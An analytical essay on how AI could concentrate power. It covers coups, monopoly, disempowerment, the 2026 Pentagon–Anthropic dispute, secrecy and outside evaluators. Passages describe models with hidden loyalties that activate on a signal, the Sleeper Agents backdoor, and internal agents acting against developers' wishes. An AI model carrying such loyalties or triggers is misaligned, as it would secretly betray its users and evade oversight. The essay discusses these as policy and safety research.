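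Released models provide another test. If Anthropic had progressed at twice its old pace in the year to October 2026 while its rivals kept to theirs, it would have gained about twelve months on them. Epoch's public index shows no such gain, and in late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Either the rivals sped up too, or Anthropic's gain was smaller than METR's central estimate, or most of it was in models that Anthropic had not released. METR's estimate for all developers together, 1.4 times the old pace, fits the first two explanations. METR suggests two other explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

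For now, *s* is probably around 2 at one lab, and the labs nearest to it seem to be keeping up. A four-month lead equal to eight months of progress at the old pace is a large commercial advantage and could matter a great deal in cyberattacks, but it is hard to see how it would let anyone dominate the world. The danger is further acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of task public models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lab four months behind can complete tasks less than half as long as those the leader can.

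### From a better model to dominance

To dominate other countries or companies, the owner of a better model would have to turn that software into money, weapons or control over things that other people need. Economic growth is the least violent way to do this, and Tom Davidson examined it for Forethought in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025).

Davidson asks whether a country with a lead in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. It could not if every economy grew at the same fixed rate, because each would keep its share of world output. But AI and robots might make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because more output would pay for more machines that do both the research and the work. A country that started first would then keep growing faster than the rest, and its share would rise. Davidson also considers resources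 that nobody yet owns, especially in space, which the leader could claim before others could reach them.

A simple calculation shows how fast growth would have to be for a lead of months to become decisive. Suppose the leading country starts with a quarter of world output, and every other country follows the same growth path four months later. The leader's extra growth is then the number of times its output doubles in four months.

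| Time output takes to double | Leader's relative gain | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 30% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 40% |
| 2 months | 4 times | 57% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 84% |
| Half a month | 256 times | 99% |

At today's growth of about 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and a four-month lead puts the leader about 1% ahead. Even if the economy doubled every year, far faster than any in history, a leader four months ahead would have less than a third of total output. To dominate through growth alone, the leader would need either a doubling time of about a month or a lead much longer than four months. With a two-year lead, doubling every four months would be enough to give the leader over 95% of output.

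Doubling an economy in a month means doubling its power stations, mines and factories too. A chip factory now takes years to build, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't do the physical work. Robots that build more robots could shorten construction times enormously, but nobody knows by how much. Trade would also work against the leader. If it sold its robots and AI services abroad, it would speed up its customers' growth, and if it refused, it would give up the revenue and perhaps the imports it needed.

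A company starts from a much weaker position than a country. If a company produced a thousandth of world output, its output would have to double about ten more times than everyone else's to equal the rest of the world's combined. To do that within a four-month lead, it would have to double its output every twelve days. The same technical lead is therefore more dangerous in the hands of a large state, which already has an economy, an army and the power to tax, than in those of a firm that has to keep paying for influence.

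Besides outgrowing its rivals, the leader could try for a military advantage so sudden that nobody had time to respond. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for superintelligent AI to provide such an advantage in a contest between states. First, military capability must increase extremely fast, because if the gains are gradual, rivals can build their own systems and roughly keep up. Second, the advantage must destroy a nuclear-armed rival's ability to threaten retaliation. Submarine-based missiles make that very difficult, and a leader that was wrong about a single submarine could lose several cities.

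Katzke and Futerman add that rivals who see such an advantage coming have strong reason to interfere before it is complete, by sabotage, coercion or a limited attack on data centres. They doubt that anyone could hide a project that large. They argue that a race between states would be self-defeating. They assume that states are well informed and care most about survival, but a slow or distracted government might not act in time.

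A company would face that interference at home first. Its data centres are in some country and draw power from that country's grid, so the government there could take control of them without a war if it learned in time what they contained.

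## What a firm with a decisive lead could do

People who warn that AI will concentrate power usually have one of three harms in mind. A small group could seize control of a country. One company could dominate its market and use the money to influence politics. Or ordinary people could gradually lose the bargaining power that comes from others needing their work. A firm with a decisive lead could contribute to all of these, but a coup takes far more power than a monopoly does, and people could lose their bargaining power even if no firm had a lead.

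Writers often treat these harms as one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list power concentration among the systemic risks, which they define as threats that no single actor intended. That definition fits the loss of bargaining power, but it fits a coup very poorly because a coup is deliberate. OpenAI's founders had a deliberate seizure of power in mind when they wrote of an "AGI dictatorship".

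### Why coups need so many people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought give the most detailed account of how AI could help a few people take power. AXRP's interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI.

A coup needs people to drive the vehicles, arrest the ministers and keep the ministries running afterwards, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament for the plotters, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

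Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is about 60% with 10 people and 0.6% with 100. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because many join whichever side they expect to win. That is why plotters try to look as though they have already won, and why a few battalions have sometimes been enough. But a plot that needs fewer people is still much more likely to succeed, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could reduce the number needed.

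**AI workers loyal to a few leaders.** A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that follow the leader's orders. The reason may be only that the systems are cheaper and faster, and nobody needs to be planning a coup. But each replacement removes a person who might have refused an illegal order. If the systems aren't instructed to put the law above the leader, the leader eventually has an administration, and perhaps an army, in which nobody will object.

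A developer could train a model with **hidden loyalties**, so that it serves customers normally while secretly serving the developer's chief executive or a few engineers. The armed forces might test the model, find nothing wrong and install it in their weapons or command systems, where it would behave normally until it received a signal. If AI systems also design their successors, the model could pass the loyalty on without further human help. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a simple version of this concealment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But responding to a crude trigger is far simpler than planning a coup. Hidden loyalties also depend on secrecy inside the developer.

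A few people at a lab or in a government could have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, break into computer systems and persuade people. They could run many copies at once, which would give a handful of plotters the equivalent of a large and very talented staff.

Only exclusive access requires a lead over everyone else. A president who wants obedient officials can use any model good enough to do their work. Hidden loyalties require a model that customers trust. They become much more dangerous with a dominant supplier, because the army, the police and the ministries could then all be using models with the same hidden loyalty, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

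AI staff could also make coups harder. If a developer trains a model to refuse illegal orders and the training works, every copy will refuse, and nobody can bribe or frighten them. Whether illegal orders are carried out would depend on one decision about training, rather than on separate decisions by a million soldiers and clerks. The paper therefore recommends rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the best systems. But the people who decide how the model is trained may be the ones who want it to obey.

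No government could yet replace most of its soldiers and officials with AI, so this remains an argument about future systems. It is a good argument because it holds even if AI has no goals of its own, as long as capable systems do what their owners ask.

### Dominance without a coup

A firm with no interest in overthrowing anyone could still use a decisive lead to decide who may compete with it. Konwinski gives a recent example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a policy that could silently make its product's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a rival AI system. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

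Anthropic had competitors only weeks or months behind, so annoyed customers could go elsewhere. With a decisive lead, it could have ignored those customers. It could also have charged each customer almost as much as the model was worth to them, or kept the model to itself and entered its customers' markets.

Money and expertise also bring political influence. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, published an essay in about 2024 warning that licences for AI developers could concentrate the work among the major companies. Small companies often can't afford the lawyers and paperwork that large ones can. The essay also criticises some officials for treating the AI giants as the only ones they need to consult. Officials do this partly out of laziness and partly because few people outside the companies know what the newest systems can do.

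Governments have dealt with monopolies before, though slowly. The US case against Google's search monopoly began in October 2020 and was still under appeal in late 2026. In those six years the best AI models went from GPT-3, which often couldn't stay coherent through a long paragraph, to agents that do a day's programming. A court order that arrives after six years would be of little use against a company whose lead became decisive within months, though it may be adequate for search engines.

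### When others no longer need people's work

Two works from 2025 describe how most people could lose power without any coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd.

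If AI does this work better and more cheaply, employers and governments no longer need people to do it. Strikes stop hurting employers, and governments stop depending on willing taxpayers and human police officers. People might keep their votes and live comfortably for a long time, while the decisions that matter depend less and less on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

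They doubt that one institution would protect people from another. If the state used taxes on AI to support everyone, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, named after the resource curse. Governments that rely on income from oil or minerals often neglect their people, because educating them brings in no extra revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that rely on income from AI to have the same incentive to neglect people.

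For example, if a government spends 10 on training a worker and this raises her lifetime earnings by 50, a 30% tax rate brings back 15, for a gain of 5. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to 20, the government gets back only 6. It then loses 4 on every worker it trains, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding the training.

Governments care about other things as well, and the oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced deaths among young children from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea reduced them only from 263 to 109. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen. It was a stable democracy before it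 found the oil, and Drago and Laine cite research finding that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage.

That is better news for existing democracies than the name "intelligence curse" suggests. Drago and Laine reply that oil states still need people to fight and to run the government, and that the Gulf monarchies built welfare states partly because they feared revolt. With AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, rulers would have less to fear. The reply is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from the economy to control of the police and the army, which also decides whether a coup succeeds.

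Some critics doubt the premises of *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. If progress stalled while people were still better at much of the work, they would keep some of their leverage.

Most of this could happen without a dominant firm. Drago and Laine expect several powerful actors, and treat domination by a single one as a separate danger. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition causes much of the damage, because a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers falls behind one that relies on machines. A monopolist could choose to be slower and kinder. The political lobbying they describe doesn't require a monopoly either. Their example is the tobacco industry, in which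 several rival companies wanted the same thing from governments.

Drago and Laine's prediction that AI labs will become the new rentiers, collecting a toll on all economic activity, requires market power. Suppose a task costs $50 in wages or $5 in computing. A lab without rivals could charge $45 and keep $40. If several labs had equally good models, they would undercut one another until the price was close to $5, and customers would keep most of the saving. A firm's dominance therefore changes who gets the money, but the worker loses the job either way, and under competition she would have to work for less than $5 to win it back.

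### Could a company hold power against a state?

Companies have ruled countries before. Early in the nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of about 200,000 and governed much of India. But it ruled far from London, under a charter from Parliament, and after the rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territories and troops.

An AI company starts with much less. It has no army, and its home government has authority over its executives and data centres. It also depends on other companies for its chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. Drago and Laine include chip makers, robot makers and electricity suppliers among those who would share control of AI, so the developer would need several partners.

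The firm would have more leverage if the government came to rely on it, which could happen without anyone making a threat. A state that got a third of its revenue from one AI firm, or whose army couldn't operate without the firm's models, would hesitate to shut the firm down.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, a leading lab, fought openly over who decides how the military may use AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on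 lethal autonomous warfare.

At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

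Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letters followed on 3 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

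Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled the parallel designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

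According to MeriTalk, the Washington judges sided with the government in April, finding that the military's need to manage its own AI supply during a war outweighed what they called a contained financial risk to one private company.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Officials had originally justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery, but by August nobody disputed that it had none. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in its contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it had broken the law by going much further.

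The September majority took the fear of sabotage more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

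Katsas worries that a supplier could build its own wishes into a model that the army then relies on, a mild form of the hidden loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Lin found no good reason to think that Anthropic would do this. But if Claude is no riskier than other models, the Pentagon can't rule this out for other suppliers either, and a supplier that planned to do it would be unlikely to announce its objections first.

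The dispute is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a leading AI company can already dictate to its own government. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and could do little except decline the sale and sue. What protection it had came from judges. But the government couldn't destroy the company either. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Eight weeks after losing in Washington, Anthropic went ahead with its record share sale.

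The evidence is weaker for a company with a decisive lead. Hegseth could drop Anthropic because he had other suppliers. Even so, officials kept negotiating after the announcement, one of them writing "we are very close here", and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. If no other supplier had come close, a boycott would have hurt the Pentagon more than the company, and Hegseth would probably have had to resort to compulsion. The law might have let him take the weights, but it is less clear that it could have secured the willing help of the engineers who knew how to improve them.

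Anthropic also acted openly throughout the Pentagon dispute. It stated its terms, missed a deadline and went to court. A company that meant to take power would hide what its best model could do until it was too late to stop the company, and we can't tell from the dispute whether officials would notice in time.

### Firm and state together

An alliance between a company and a head of state is more dangerous than a company acting alone. A chief executive who wants to rule a country lacks soldiers. A president has soldiers, but they may refuse to help him stay in office illegally, and the company's AI could replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts heads of state and senior officials, as well as the leaders of AI projects, as possible plotters. A single national AI project would put both groups in one organisation from the start.

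The state's strength in the Anthropic dispute is less comforting given the two uses that Anthropic refused, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These are among the uses for which a government most needs people's cooperation today. Secret police need informers and clerks, and armies need soldiers willing to fire. Anthropic's main stated reasons were that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. But in January Amodei had also written that firm limits were needed to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including within democracies.

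*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, offers a serious defense of the Pentagon. It argues that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A private veto is also a poor way to settle what an army may do, because voters, who can remove a president, have no say in who runs Anthropic.

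Still, permission for "all lawful uses" protects people only if something stops the unlawful ones. At present, soldiers and officials provide part of that protection because they can recognise an illegal order and refuse it. A contract clause doesn't make software do the same. Congress could require software to refuse illegal orders, and could also require the military to keep people in the positions where a refusal would matter. Without such rules, a president whose supplier objects can look for another that won't.

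### Who raises the concern in 2026

Sam Altman warns, as he did in 2015, that a few people could end up controlling AI. In an August 2026 podcast interview, he said that people frightened by AI's dangers might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so let a small group take charge. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who wants more government regulation. Altman was worried about Google in 2015 and is apparently worried about Anthropic now, and each was his strongest competitor at the time. His warning may be sincere, but OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, though it has released two open-weight ones.

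Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have called on American developers to release weights. The main reason, Wheatley reports, is that they might otherwise lose customers to Chinese companies. All three would probably benefit. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Microsoft rents out servers, and Meta has less to lose by giving its models away while they trail the leading ones.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants public and philanthropic money for a "research commons" where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private lab. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets. He and his allies would presumably help run it and decide who got computing time. He is open about this request, and his account of how few people can now work at the frontier is accurate regardless of who receives the money.

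Anthropic also has an interest. Its refusal lost it government business but supported its reputation for caution, which helps it recruit staff and win customers. Drago and Laine later founded a start-up, Workshop Labs, to build AI that keeps individuals economically useful, much as their essay recommends. Kulveit and colleagues, most of them at universities and research institutes, have the smallest commercial interest. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe, and breaking up a dominant firm would not stop it.

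## What keeping development closed adds

Anthropic fought the Pentagon publicly, but a company that wanted to escape control would keep its best model secret. The fourth premise is that closed development makes this possible, because outsiders can't check the company's work. "Closed" usually means that the weights are private, but a developer can also withhold its research, safety tests or plans, and it can publish any one of these without the others.

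### What a developer can keep private

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He judged each by its effect on two problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good (the political problem).

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's long-term judgement | Main reason |
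|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific findings | Probably harmful once advanced AI is close | Rivals draw level, so the leader can't afford to slow down |
| Data | Much like code | Often useful for only one application, and may contain private information |
| Safety techniques and known risks | Good | Other developers can use them and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
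| Goals, plans and governance | Good | Outsiders can supervise the project, and rivals have more reason to trust it |

He thought almost any openness was useful in the short term, because it gets existing technology to more people at lower cost. He didn't list model weights separately. Releasing them is a bigger step than publishing research, since it gives people a finished model.

Bostrom had two reasons for wanting outsiders to help with safety. A developer soon finds out if its model can't write a working program, but it may get no clear sign that the model is unsafe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer. Outsiders are also more likely to choose to work on safety than on performance, because safety benefits everyone while better performance mostly benefits the developer. He acknowledged that an unusually careful group might be worse off if it let in less careful people, but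 added that most groups will think they are unusually careful.

Openness about goals could also make a race less intense. If rivals expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to cut corners to get there first. Bostrom suggested that rivals could arrange this through joint research and by holding shares in one another's companies. Google's stake in Anthropic has some of this effect, although Google presumably bought it to make money.

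In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed that developers reveal a system's goals without revealing how to build it. A developer would publish the objective function, the code that defines the goal the system is built to pursue, and withhold the code that achieves it. This would tell the public less about today's models than she hoped, because nobody can write down all of a language model's goals as a formula. A developer can publish a description of how it wants the model to behave, but readers have to trust that training produced that behavior.

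### Open research and a closer race

If everyone has the same code and research, only compute and data still separate the developers, and leads shrink. That can leave too little time for safety work. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the system works. A developer with a one-year lead can stop to build it, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, perhaps to a rival that doesn't intend to build one at all. Bostrom made the same argument about a mechanism that makes an AI safe but a hundred times slower.

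He granted that a closer race serves OpenAI's founding aim of making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. People alive today might well prefer a closer race, since it improves their chance of getting a share. But if the aim is to avoid human extinction or another permanent disaster, he thought a closer race would probably do more harm than good.

The argument is sound, but it supports secrecy less now than in 2017. The leading labs publish much less than they used to, yet their released models are still only weeks or months apart. Whichever lab is ahead would probably lose its lead if it paused for six months, so secrecy hasn't given the labs the spare time that Bostrom wanted to protect. Secrecy might still provide that time if one lab has an unreleased model far ahead of the others.

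Secrecy also favours large research groups, as Bostrom illustrated with a small model. Suppose AGI needs three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each within a few years. Ten researchers working together have about a 9.6% chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret and has to find all three ideas, the group is about 870 times as likely to succeed as the individual, because (9.56)³ ≈ 870. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only about 9.6 times as likely to succeed.

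Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is the clearest way secrecy could help a big company pull away. It works only if developers mainly lack ideas. If they mostly lack compute, publishing the ideas leaves the company with the most chips in the lead, as Karpathy feared in 2018. Bostrom concluded that he couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

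Bostrom thought openness was safer early on, because ideas published many years before AGI would have spread by then anyway. A lab could therefore publish at first and stop later, as OpenAI's founders were planning to do in January 2016. But Bostrom argued that if a lab can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share AGI, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness.

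### When only a few people know

A company can benefit greatly from a model it never sells. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse dangerous requests, and may also let a model read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. A customer's chatbot doesn't have this access to the developer's servers, so some of the riskiest uses of a model can take place before outsiders know it exists.

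One danger of closed development is that a model with goals its makers didn't intend could affect the training of its successors, and another is that the company's leaders could gain power without anyone noticing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects both. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the first AGI will remain a closely guarded secret for some months. He defines AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

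He guessed that the public was already learning of new capabilities three to nine months after they first existed. The delays that Cloutier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 fall within that range. He expects companies to wait longer with AGI, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down.

During that time, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group would decide what to do about their findings. Kokotajlo's examples of what they would have to settle include whom the AI should obey if the government and the company disagree, whether the security team may use it to identify employees who are leaking, and whether it is only pretending when it behaves well. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to work out whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo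 expects AGI developers to have arguments with similar stakes, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

More reviewers would help most with a flaw that is hard to see. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of noticing it, 30 reviewers have a 45% chance of catching it and 300 have a 99.8% chance. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers who use the same tests tend to miss the same things. That is a reason to want reviewers from different places, which a company's own safety team can't provide however large it gets.

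The same few people could use the AI to keep themselves in power. Kokotajlo doesn't assume they would start with bad intentions. They might, for example, fear prosecution for reckless decisions they had made and ask the AI how to avoid it.

He also doubts that telling the government would be much of a check. If a president first heard of the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. But if the company had already told him and asked for help keeping it from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The company's leaders therefore have a selfish reason to inform the White House and nobody else.

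Kokotajlo wants companies to keep their model weights private, accepting the usual argument that secrecy keeps dangerous technology from thieves and terrorists. But he also wants them to tell the public what their best internal models can do, publish their case for believing the models are safe, and let employees criticise that case openly. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. The researchers would use the models through the company's own service, as customers do, so they wouldn't need copies.

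Openness would let rivals learn some things sooner. Kokotajlo used to oppose it for that reason, but he now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that China's government would find out anyway. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

The example is good evidence that secrecy can fail against a determined state, but most rival labs don't have a spy service. News of what is possible can help them too, as it did when OpenAI released o1-preview. Kokotajlo probably underrates this risk, but it still seems smaller than the risk of having a few dozen people check a system that could do everyone's work.

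A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's essay doubted that openness would spread power, arguing that power belongs to whoever chooses the AI's goals. If the company goes public about its work, the president could, in the reader's view, take over that choice, and no existing process would let humanity as a whole make it. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's hopes about power, but it doesn't affect his argument about safety, because more people could still look for flaws whoever was in charge.

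Secrecy makes a closed firm seem more dangerous than a developer that publishes its work, but not more dangerous than a state. Leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing funding. Unlike a company, a military project never has to sell a product that outsiders can test.

### What outside assessors can see

A more modest remedy is to let a few trusted outsiders into the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as an employee. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions about risk.

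Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks.

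METR's earlier reviews show why a second reader is useful. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could do all of it.

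The next report, in August, had a public and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false. Without METR, outsiders would probably not have found out about the company's uncertainty.

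METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models was more frustrating for readers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, which covers much more than the narrow categories it announced in October.

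A pilot earlier in the year had gone better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, beyond the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

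Companies probably disclose more about misbehaving agents than about faster research in large part because they can report that an agent misbehaved without revealing how to build it. To show why its research has sped up, a company has to discuss compute and training methods, which it most wants to hide from rivals. Bostrom recommended openness about plans and caution about technical details. That advice is hard to follow here because the best evidence of how fast a company is moving is technical.

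Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no in September, before Anthropic announced the October terms. Gyges argued that METR has too few people, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees, ties close enough that an accountant would often have to refuse the audit.

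Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. A bank can't dismiss its inspectors, but Anthropic could end METR's access and would risk little except its reputation. The charge that METR isn't independent looks weaker, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in two reviews this year. Friendship could still affect what METR chooses to investigate, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

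Other researchers can't repeat METR's work either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic says Hugging Face is in early discussions about becoming an evaluator too, so Solaiman's company has an interest in the matter.

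OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary, so how much the auditors see and publish will probably depend on each company's contract with them.

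### What the law requires

Laws can require a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper compared both with the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

| Law | What large developers must disclose, and to whom | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
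| California, SB 53 | To the public: a safety framework that covers internal use, and a report before each new model's release. To the state: confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter, and critical incidents within 15 days | The test results and data behind the summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but critical incidents within 72 hours. Developers must also register and renew every two years | The same, and which internal systems a registered developer runs |
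| European Union, AI Act and code | To regulators: a high-level safety framework, serious incidents at any stage, and detailed reports on models placed on the market | Most test results for models used only inside the company |

Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model can go from a few experiments to daily work without anyone making a single decision to deploy it. The developer also chooses its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different system, although each change seemed minor. If Anthropic really is improving its models at twice the old pace, the three months between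 summaries now allow for about six months of progress at the old pace.

Regulators can't easily check the summaries. A state official who received only Anthropic's public wording in August could not have learned from it that the private estimate was so close to two. Other industries face stricter rules. In the United States, nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people.

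A federal bill from September 2025 would have let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. But officials would first have had to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would have covered only models that left the developer's custody. A company could have run a powerful model internally for years without giving officials a reason to investigate. New York's register partly solves this problem by requiring developers to identify themselves.

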